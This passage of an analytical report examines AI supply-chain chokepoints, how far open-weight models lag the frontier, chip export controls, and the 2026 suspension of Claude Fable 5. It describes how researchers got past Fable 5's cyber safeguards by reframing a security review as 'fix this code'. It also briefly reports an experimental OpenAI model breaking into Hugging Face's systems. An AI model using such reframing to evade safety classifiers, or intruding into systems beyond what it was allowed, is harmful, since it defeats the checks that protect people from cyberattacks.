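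The best evidence that changing users' minds can reduce harm comes from an advertising campaign that involved no closures. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google advertisements warning British users who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets kept rising at least as fast as before. Most of the closures lack a comparison like the one the United States provides here. Growth resumed in Britain within a few months of the campaign's end, so this deterrent also had to be maintained.

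Driving away casual users can be worthwhile even if committed ones remain. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), written by the team behind the later booter study, argues that turning booters from an easy tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals would be a win in itself. It would keep some teenagers out of crime, although victims would benefit little if the number of attacks stayed the same.

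Losing casual users matters more for propaganda, because its harm depends partly on how many people see it. VOX-Pol's *Telegram Deplatforming ISIS Has Given Them Something to Fight For* describes supporters who drifted away after Twitter began removing jihadist accounts. One had married and was expecting a child, and another was busy with school. A few stories can't show how common this was, but closures may be most likely to drive away people like these, who don't care enough to follow the group to another app.

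## Which parts of AI can be replaced if they are removed?

A dark-web drug market needs little more than a server, some software and customers who trust it. A leading AI model depends on a much longer chain of suppliers. Factories use specialised machines to make chips and memory, datacentres house the chips, and labs use them to train models. Some labs publish their models' weights, and hosting companies run those models for paying users. The table gives rough estimates of how hard each part would be to replace.

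| Part | Suppliers | Time to replace | What its loss affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | One for the most advanced lithography machines | Probably many years | Future chips |
| Chip and memory factories | A handful | Several years | Future chips |
| Datacentres | Many | Hours or days to rent chips elsewhere, a year or more to build | Models running there and training in progress |
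| Labs | Three at or near the top, several close behind | Months, for a rival to match its best model | Its closed services and its future models |
| Published weights | Anyone with a copy | Hours, to download another copy | Nothing, unless every copy disappears |
| Hosting companies | Many | Minutes to days | People without their own hardware |
| Users | Millions | Not applicable | That user's activity |

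The part of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers is lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that factories use for the most advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet made a working chip with it, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

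TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but a chip designer would have to adapt its design to their manufacturing processes before switching. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that these chips use.

If ASML or TSMC were lost, existing models would keep running because chips already in datacentres would work for years, but later models would be affected. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier systems doubles about every six months. At that rate, a developer limited to today's training scale would have a quarter of the frontier's compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. If the whole industry lost its supply, progress would probably slow for everyone, rather than one developer falling behind.

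Datacentres are easier to replace, at least for running a finished model, because developers can copy the weights to any site with enough suitable chips. Replacing a site in the middle of a frontier training run is harder because few other sites have enough free chips, though developers can spread training over several sites.

Several labs can now do similar work. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's capability index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Ordinary users might not notice much difference even further down the field. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, Google's best model scored 1527 in late November and Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 1488, as the Chinese technology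 site IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). On the usual formula for such ratings, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is the difference in score. A difference of 39 points gives 56%, not far from a coin toss. But these votes measure what people like, which is a poor guide to whether a model can find a software flaw. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked below Kimi K3.

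### Why nobody can recall published weights

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). During those eleven days, the company could have decided to keep the weights private, or the Chinese government could have ordered it to, but neither could take the model back after the release.

Weights are ordinary computer files. Once they are published, their developer has no complete list of who holds them, and a copy can run on a machine with no internet connection. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, therefore says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and a court order leads 99.9% of them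 to delete it. Ten people still have copies, and any one of them could supply the other 9,990 again.

Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, though one person or automated system may download the same model many times. About 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, start from Qwen. These derivatives make a recall even harder because their makers have changed some of the weights, so a search for exact copies of the original files would miss them.

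A ban would also have to define what it covers. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a US ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, or to a version improved by an American start-up and hosted by someone else in Europe. Some people with copies use them for cyber defence. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate, after hosted models had blocked the work.

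Governments can still stop new open-weight models from being released. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), by July 2026 the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to restrict such models. China later proposed export controls, which Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply, though it has not done so. If every developer stopped publishing weights, existing open-weight models would keep their abilities, but a four-month lag behind the frontier would grow to sixteen months after a year, as long as closed models kept improving.

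### What it takes to run a large model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Engineers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits each, which allows only 16 different values, Kimi K3 needs

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. At 16 bits each it would need 5.6 terabytes.

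The smaller version fits on a pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive and would take about three hours to download over a fast, one-gigabit-per-second home connection. Running it at a useful speed is much more expensive, because the weights have to fit in fast memory close to the chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 H100s. Eight newer chips with 192 gigabytes each would also be enough, with a little room left for the text the model is processing. A server of this kind typically costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

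Some designs reduce the computation a model needs but not the memory. An Alibaba model from July 2025 has 235 billion parameters and uses only 22 billion of them at a time. It still needs about 118 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, because the next word may require a different 22 billion.

Some smaller models should run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b needs about 10 gigabytes and Google's Gemma 4 31B about 16. Alibaba's hosted Qwen 3.5 Flash, a model of similar size with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score ten months earlier. Shrinking Qwen 3.5 Flash to fit a laptop might lower its score a little. Somebody who lost access to datacentre chips would therefore be left with a less capable model than somebody who lost access only to closed models.

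More computation at run time can partly make up for a weaker model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a method that combines many attempts at the same problem. It brought a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, level with larger models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Good software around a model also helps, and others can copy it once somebody has worked out how to build it. Published weights can therefore become more useful after release even if nobody trains them further.

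People without suitable hardware can pay a company to host a model for them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. That was twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. Closing Fireworks would inconvenience many customers, but another host could load the same weights.

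A rule that applied to every large host would be harder to avoid. Ansari describes proposals for hosts to check who their customers are, as banks do, and to track how much computing each customer buys. A customer could try to avoid these checks by dividing the work among several companies or countries. Software can recognise AI training from patterns such as power use, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their training.

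### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI's four-month figure is the average lag across every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no model had been clearly better. The lag is the time from that date to the day being measured.

Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. That was higher than GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Judged by these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind on the day of its release. The lag then grew daily until a better open-weight model appeared, so an average is more informative than a figure for one release.

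The scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these samples. This generous standard is useful for estimating when a capability might have become available. A stricter standard, which requires the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, would give an average lag of six months and is useful for estimating when the capability probably became available. Both standards may underestimate the lag, partly because labs sometimes keep their most capable models private.

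AISI measured models' cyber skills directly by giving them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese lab Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack by themselves. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this network than Claude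 Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for cyber tasks even when it was released. The range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The open-weight models were cheaper to use. An attempt at a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. About 70 attempts with DeepSeek cost as much as one with Opus, but repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stops.

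Other evaluators' estimates differ. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability, not just cyber skills. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6. The National Law Review describes that as a gap of about six months, but the two models were released just over four months apart.

Later figures don't show a steady trend. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, was 6-7 months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. An open-weight model can even lead on a narrow task. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports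 that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability, because being four months behind matters much more just after a big jump than during a quiet period. AISI saw some of its biggest ever jumps in cyber skill in two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. That summer, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models. According to The Decoder, the testers used real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs website code, and Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of attack.

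### Chip export controls as a test

The best real test of an AI chokepoint began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls, which were tightened a year later, limit chip performance and also cover chipmaking equipment, notably ASML's EUV machines. Ansari says compute suits this kind of control because large training runs need big sites that use a lot of power and are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and officials can count the calculations.

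There is some evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that embargoes on advanced chips were. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took about 10²⁵ operations to train. It estimates that GPT-5, released eight months earlier, took more than six times as many, although it labels that estimate speculative.

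Besides chip controls, a lack of money could also help explain this difference, since some Chinese labs have far less than their American rivals. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, while Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual rate of revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. Even if Z.ai doubled its revenue in 2026, as it had done each year since 2022, Anthropic's would be about 300 times as large. Money explains the difference less well for Alibaba or Tencent, which are rich companies.

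The lag between open-weight and closed models is also inconclusive evidence of whether export controls have slowed Chinese AI. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in 2023–25 to four in early 2026, while AISI's estimates of the lag in cyber capabilities fell. Neither measures Chinese progress directly, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed. The controls have also changed. In December 2025, for instance, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

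Chinese developers have also found ways to do more with less compute. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of GPT-5's estimated compute, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0 less than six months after GPT-5 came out. The saving may have come partly from distillation and partly from methods that other labs had published. But having more chips is still an advantage. In the cost model by Pilz and his co-authors, a lab with a bigger budget can use the same improvement to build a stronger system.

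Smuggling is another way round the controls. US prosecutors said in December 2025 that one network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. What such a quantity could do depends on the size of the model:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip).

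The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and assumes that each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. It leaves out the experiments that come before a final training run.

| Model | Operations to train | Time on 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 34 days |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 56 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | About a year |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | About eight years |

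The last two estimates of operations are speculative, but the differences are large enough that sizeable errors would not erase them. A smuggling network of this size could supply a lab that was content to stay some months behind the frontier, but not one that wanted to lead. Someone who only wanted to run Kimi K3 would need 18 of these chips, and export controls are unlikely to stop a determined buyer from getting that few.

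Chinese-made chips are another alternative. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. Huawei's chips were good enough for inference. The report is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of what Huawei's chips can do now.

Ansari points out that the controls assume abilities that governments don't have. Officials would need to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, notice when a dealer in another country resells it, and stop people from renting equivalent computing or combining many weaker chips. Chips that measured and reported their own use would help. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop this technology and another four years to spread it widely enough. By then chipmaking may no longer be concentrated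 in so few companies, and governments would have lost much of their ability to require the technology.

### Which points can export controls reach?

An export control requires a seller to get permission before supplying a foreign customer, so it works only while the seller can still withhold the product. ASML can withhold machines, Nvidia can withhold chips, and a datacentre operator can refuse remote customers. The developer of a closed model can switch it off, as Anthropic did for all its customers when the US government restricted Fable 5. A developer can't withhold a model whose weights are already public.

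Khawam's case for using export controls after publication depends on choosing the right chokepoints. On the evidence above, the best candidates are chipmaking equipment, large orders of chips and large amounts of rented computing. Controls on these could delay the next strong open-weight model and make it more expensive to serve today's models to millions of people, but they would do little to stop one criminal from running a model on a rented server.

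Even a control on the right chokepoint only delays progress. According to an article in Just Security, limits on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays. But the article argues that export controls can no longer decide which country leads in AI, because developers worldwide now build on each other's open models. The training figures support the narrower claim that a country can get close behind the leader with few chips, but probably can't take the lead without many more.

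### How AI differs from a terrorist network

Price's explanation of why terrorist leaders are hard to replace doesn't apply to published weights. Hezbollah could make Qassem its leader but couldn't give him Nasrallah's 32 years of experience in the post, whereas a copy of Kimi K3 has all the abilities of the original as soon as somebody loads it. Closed models are more like leaders, because a user who loses one has to settle for a different model. Unlike a new leader, who can learn on the job, a copied model stays the same until somebody with chips and skill trains it further.

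The people who misuse a model also don't need contact with each other. In the network of nine people described earlier, arresting Eve separated two groups who could reach each other only through her. A thousand fraudsters who have each downloaded the same model no longer depend on a central supplier, and they don't need orders, a shared belief or a trusted courier. Arresting one of them therefore has no direct effect on the other 999.

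Frontier AI training is more vulnerable to the loss of a single supplier than most armed groups are. Armed groups can buy rifles and explosives from many sellers, but only ASML makes the EUV machines used to produce the most advanced AI chips. Removing ASML would do more lasting damage to future AI models than removing any one lab, though the damage would take much longer to appear than the confusion that follows the death of an armed group's leader.

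Governments can find frontier labs more easily than the central members of armed groups. Armed groups under pressure hide these members, and incomplete information is one reason police often arrest the wrong people. Frontier labs have public addresses, and satellites can detect the heat from a large datacentre. Someone running a small model on a laptop is much harder to find, even compared with a member of a secret cell, who has to communicate with the others.

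## What happened when one AI model was withdrawn?

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the closest thing to a real test of removing one leading AI model. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look useful for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

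### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

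The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before supplying either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees. US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order covered a German engineer in California as well as one in Berlin.

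Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. Even checking passports at login wouldn't have been enough. National Law Review points out that companies had built the models into their own software, so a foreign employee might use Fable 5 through an office tool without ever logging in to Anthropic. Anthropic could be sure of complying that evening only by shutting out everyone.

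Lawyers dispute whether the department had the power to do this. Export-control experts told Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, that customers use AI models remotely and that the regulations don't cover remote access. According to S&P Global, Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, said such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The department can therefore act quickly in an emergency, but fewer people examine the evidence first.

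### Was Fable 5 more dangerous than the models that remained?

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials gave their reasons mainly through the press. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), summarising Reuters' reporting, says the government also feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries might misuse advanced AI. Kessler said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

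Anthropic replied that the Amazon report showed nothing special about Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, identified the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

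The best outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the consultancy Luta Security, who read the Amazon report. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked her to review it, so she was not wholly independent. According to her description, quoted in Willison (2026), Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code". After several manual steps, the researchers turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work.

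More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Many of them wanted to use the models in their own work, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how dangerous the models were. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned the government's motives, citing its hostility toward Anthropic.

Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's review both indicate that the report was weak evidence of an unusual danger. Fable 5 could still have been more dangerous than its rivals, because a test that every model passes can't measure how much stronger the strongest one is. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model. The more serious worry was that someone might find a wider bypass and get that ability out of Fable 5. Anthropic says nobody had found one in thousands of hours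 of attempts before the release, though it expects someone eventually will.

### What changed before the models came back

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but kept the controls on Fable 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose who used it. On 30 June the Commerce Department removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

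The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. If Opus 4.8 could already find the same flaws, as Anthropic's tests suggest, the classifier did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, there was less reason for an emergency order, but this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

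The suspension did not lower the highest level of AI capability, because Anthropic kept the model's weights. It could have slowed work on the next model, since many of Anthropic's foreign-born staff also lost access for two weeks. The order may have affected other developers too. A person familiar with the episode told Axios that it amounted to a licensing system and that companies would now be careful not to antagonize the White House.

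### Most Fable 5 users had a good substitute

Opus 4.8, which remained available, had come out only 12 days before Fable 5. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) treats the suspension as a natural experiment because it forced the same programmers to change models for reasons unrelated to their work.

Hua used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A programmer who wants to change a project submits a pull request, and somebody then decides whether to merge it. Claude's programming tool can add the model's name to a pull request. Hua found 297 programmers whose pull requests named Fable 5 during the three days before the shutdown and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5.

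Among the first group's pull requests that named a Claude model, 82.3% named Fable 5 while it was available. During the suspension, 0.9% named it and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. These shares leave out pull requests that named no Claude model, so they don't measure how many developers switched to another company's models.

Hua then checked whether losing Fable 5 made developers' work less likely to be merged within seven days. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts any change in the comparison group. If Fable 5 users' merge rate had fallen by three percentage points during the suspension and the other developers' by two, Hua would attribute one point to the loss of the model. The final estimate is

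effect of access = (*β₁* + *β₃*) ÷ 2,

where *β₁* is the adjusted difference between the period before the shutdown and the suspension, and *β₃* is the difference between the period after access returned and the suspension. The result was 1.4 percentage points in favour of having Fable 5, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard programming test, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8, but this lead made no clear difference to the work that developers finished.

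Merge rates are a crude measure of a model's effect, however. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the people who had written them, so a merge mostly meant that the author was satisfied. The groups' merge rates may also have diverged for other reasons. Comparing the weeks before the release with the suspension, two periods when nobody had Fable 5, gave a difference of −2.6 points, which was not statistically significant but was larger than the estimated effect of the model.

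The developers submitted about as much work during the suspension (5.0 pull requests each per day) as before the release (4.8). After access returned, only 26.9% of their pull requests named Fable 5. Part of this drop was probably inevitable, because Hua had chosen people who tried the model in its first three days, when it was a novelty. Anthropic had also limited how much subscribers could use it. Hua suspects that the older model could already do most of the tasks people gave the models. If so, losing the best model would matter much more to someone attempting an unusually hard task, which might include a sophisticated cyberattack.

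### Did a Chinese model take Anthropic's customers?

Many news reports linked the shutdown to the success of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The most detailed figures are in *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026), an analysis on yage.ai. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. Anthropic's share of the text sent through OpenRouter rose from 19.1% in the week before Fable 5's release to 20.7% in release week, then fell to 17.6% in late June. The reported share for Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. The analysis concludes that GLM gained most of the share Anthropic lost.

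The daily and weekly figures for GLM are inconsistent. In the daily data, an older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. That is 0.44 trillion a week, or 1.8% of OpenRouter's 24 trillion, but the weekly table gives GLM's share as zero. The weekly shares are close to the daily figures for GLM-5.2 alone, so the weekly table probably left out GLM-5.1. The last column below includes both models. The daily data omit 21 June, so the figure for that week is approximate.

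| Week in June | All traffic, trillion tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic, trillion tokens | GLM's share as published | GLM's share from daily data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% | 1.8% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% | 1.3% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% | About 8% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% | 7.2% |

On the corrected figures, GLM gained most of its share in one jump and then slipped slightly. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5% from release week to late June but was still 23% higher than before the release. Anthropic's share fell partly because the whole platform grew.

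Market shares can't show which users switched to which models. If Anthropic had kept the 19.1% share it had before the release, it would have handled about 0.5 trillion more tokens in the last week of June. GLM's traffic had grown by about 1.9 trillion. Even if all the tokens Anthropic lost had gone to GLM, they would explain only about a quarter of GLM's growth, or about half if Anthropic's loss is measured from its release-week share instead. MiniMax, a Chinese developer whose models nobody had banned, lost 4.3 percentage points of market share between release week and late June, while Anthropic lost 3.1.

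The weekly shares also probably omit some traffic. The eight listed companies' shares add up to 99.8% in the first week, which leaves only 0.2% for every other developer on the platform, including the developer of GLM-5.1. Small changes in share may therefore not mean much.

### Which came first, the ban or the launch?

GLM-5.2 appeared so soon after the shutdown that their effects are hard to separate. The analysis gives its release as 16 June, "exactly one day after" the ban, but the ban was on 12 June. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* dates the start of the rollout to 13 June, and OpenRouter's *GLM 5.2* (2026) gives both 15 and 16 June on the same page.

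Most of these dates seem to refer to different stages of the launch. According to Nolan's *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*, Z.ai gave the model to subscribers of its programming service on Saturday 13 June and promised to publish the weights the following week. Developers could use it through OpenRouter from 15 or 16 June, and the yage.ai analysis dates the release of the weights to 17 June. The time difference between China and the US might explain the one-day discrepancy on OpenRouter. The US order arrived early on Saturday morning Beijing time, which means Z.ai launched the model within hours of it. Z.ai must have built GLM-5.2 before it knew about the ban, although it could have brought the launch forward.

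The daily figures suggest that the launch of GLM-5.2 did more than the ban on Fable 5 to increase use of GLM models. From 13 to 15 June, when Fable 5 was unavailable and OpenRouter had not yet recorded any traffic for GLM-5.2, use of GLM-5.1 was below its earlier average. Use of GLM models rose sharply only on 16 June. But GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to attract Fable 5's users, and some of them may have tried GLM-5.2 because they had just lost a better model.

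OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. In the first week of June, four Chinese companies, none of which makes GLM, handled two-thirds of the traffic, while OpenAI, whose models are among the most widely used elsewhere, handled 3.4%. This suggests that many of the platform's users care a lot about price, and GLM-5.2 cost a tenth as much as Fable 5. Counting tokens also gives more weight to models that use more text to do the same job.

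GLM-5.2 was a commercial substitute for Fable 5, but a less capable one. It scored 51 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 56 for Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Users who wanted the most capable replacement for Fable 5 could still buy at least two better models. Under the capability-gap model from the start of this reference, their loss is the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, however many people chose GLM-5.2.

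### Nobody appears to have counted harmful use

Neither dataset shows whether the suspension prevented any harm. Hua measured programming work, and OpenRouter's figures mix legitimate and harmful requests. No published count appears to compare cyberattacks, frauds or blocked requests before, during and after the suspension.

Such a comparison would have been difficult, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and there was little misuse to serve as a baseline. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. It could have counted suspicious requests to Fable 5 before the shutdown and checked whether the same accounts sent such requests to Opus 4.8 afterwards. But it would still have missed anyone who moved to another company's model or ran an open-weight one privately.

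Moussouris argues that the restrictions harmed defenders without impeding attackers. She also wrote in July that the cut-off had inconvenienced Chinese developers, who partly rely on distillation from American models, but had not slowed them down. These are an expert's judgements rather than measurements, though she may be right. The harm to defenders is easier to establish, if not its extent, because the organisations using Mythos 5 to look for flaws lost it for two weeks or more.

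### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic had restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a different way. In April 2026 it gave the model to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let the makers of important software find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

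The recall in June cut off both attackers and defenders from the new models, whereas Glasswing let defenders use Mythos Preview while keeping it from most attackers. A recall can still allow time for repairs that don't require the withdrawn model, such as improving its safeguards or fixing known flaws. Restricting a model before its general release also gives defenders time to find new flaws with it.

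How much good that time does depends on how fast people can make repairs. After a model reports a possible flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real, tell the people who maintain the software and wait for them to write a patch. Users then have to install it. As a simple illustration,

repairs made in time = *r* × (*T* − *d*),

where *T* is the number of months before attackers get a comparable model, *d* is the delay before repairs begin and *r* is the number of repairs a month after that. With invented values of six months, two months and 100 repairs, defenders fix 400 flaws in time. Cutting the initial delay by one month would raise that to 500, the same gain as keeping the restriction for an extra month.

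### What did the defenders fix?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. Mozilla, which had staff to repair its own product, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75 by 22 May. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic notes that it may have missed some patches, and that the usual 90-day period before researchers make flaws public was still in its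 early stages.

Later figures are little better. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public list of flaws when the project was nearly five months old. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found that Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings but marked only 202 as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421 fixed. By either count, fewer than 2% of the findings had led to a recorded repair.

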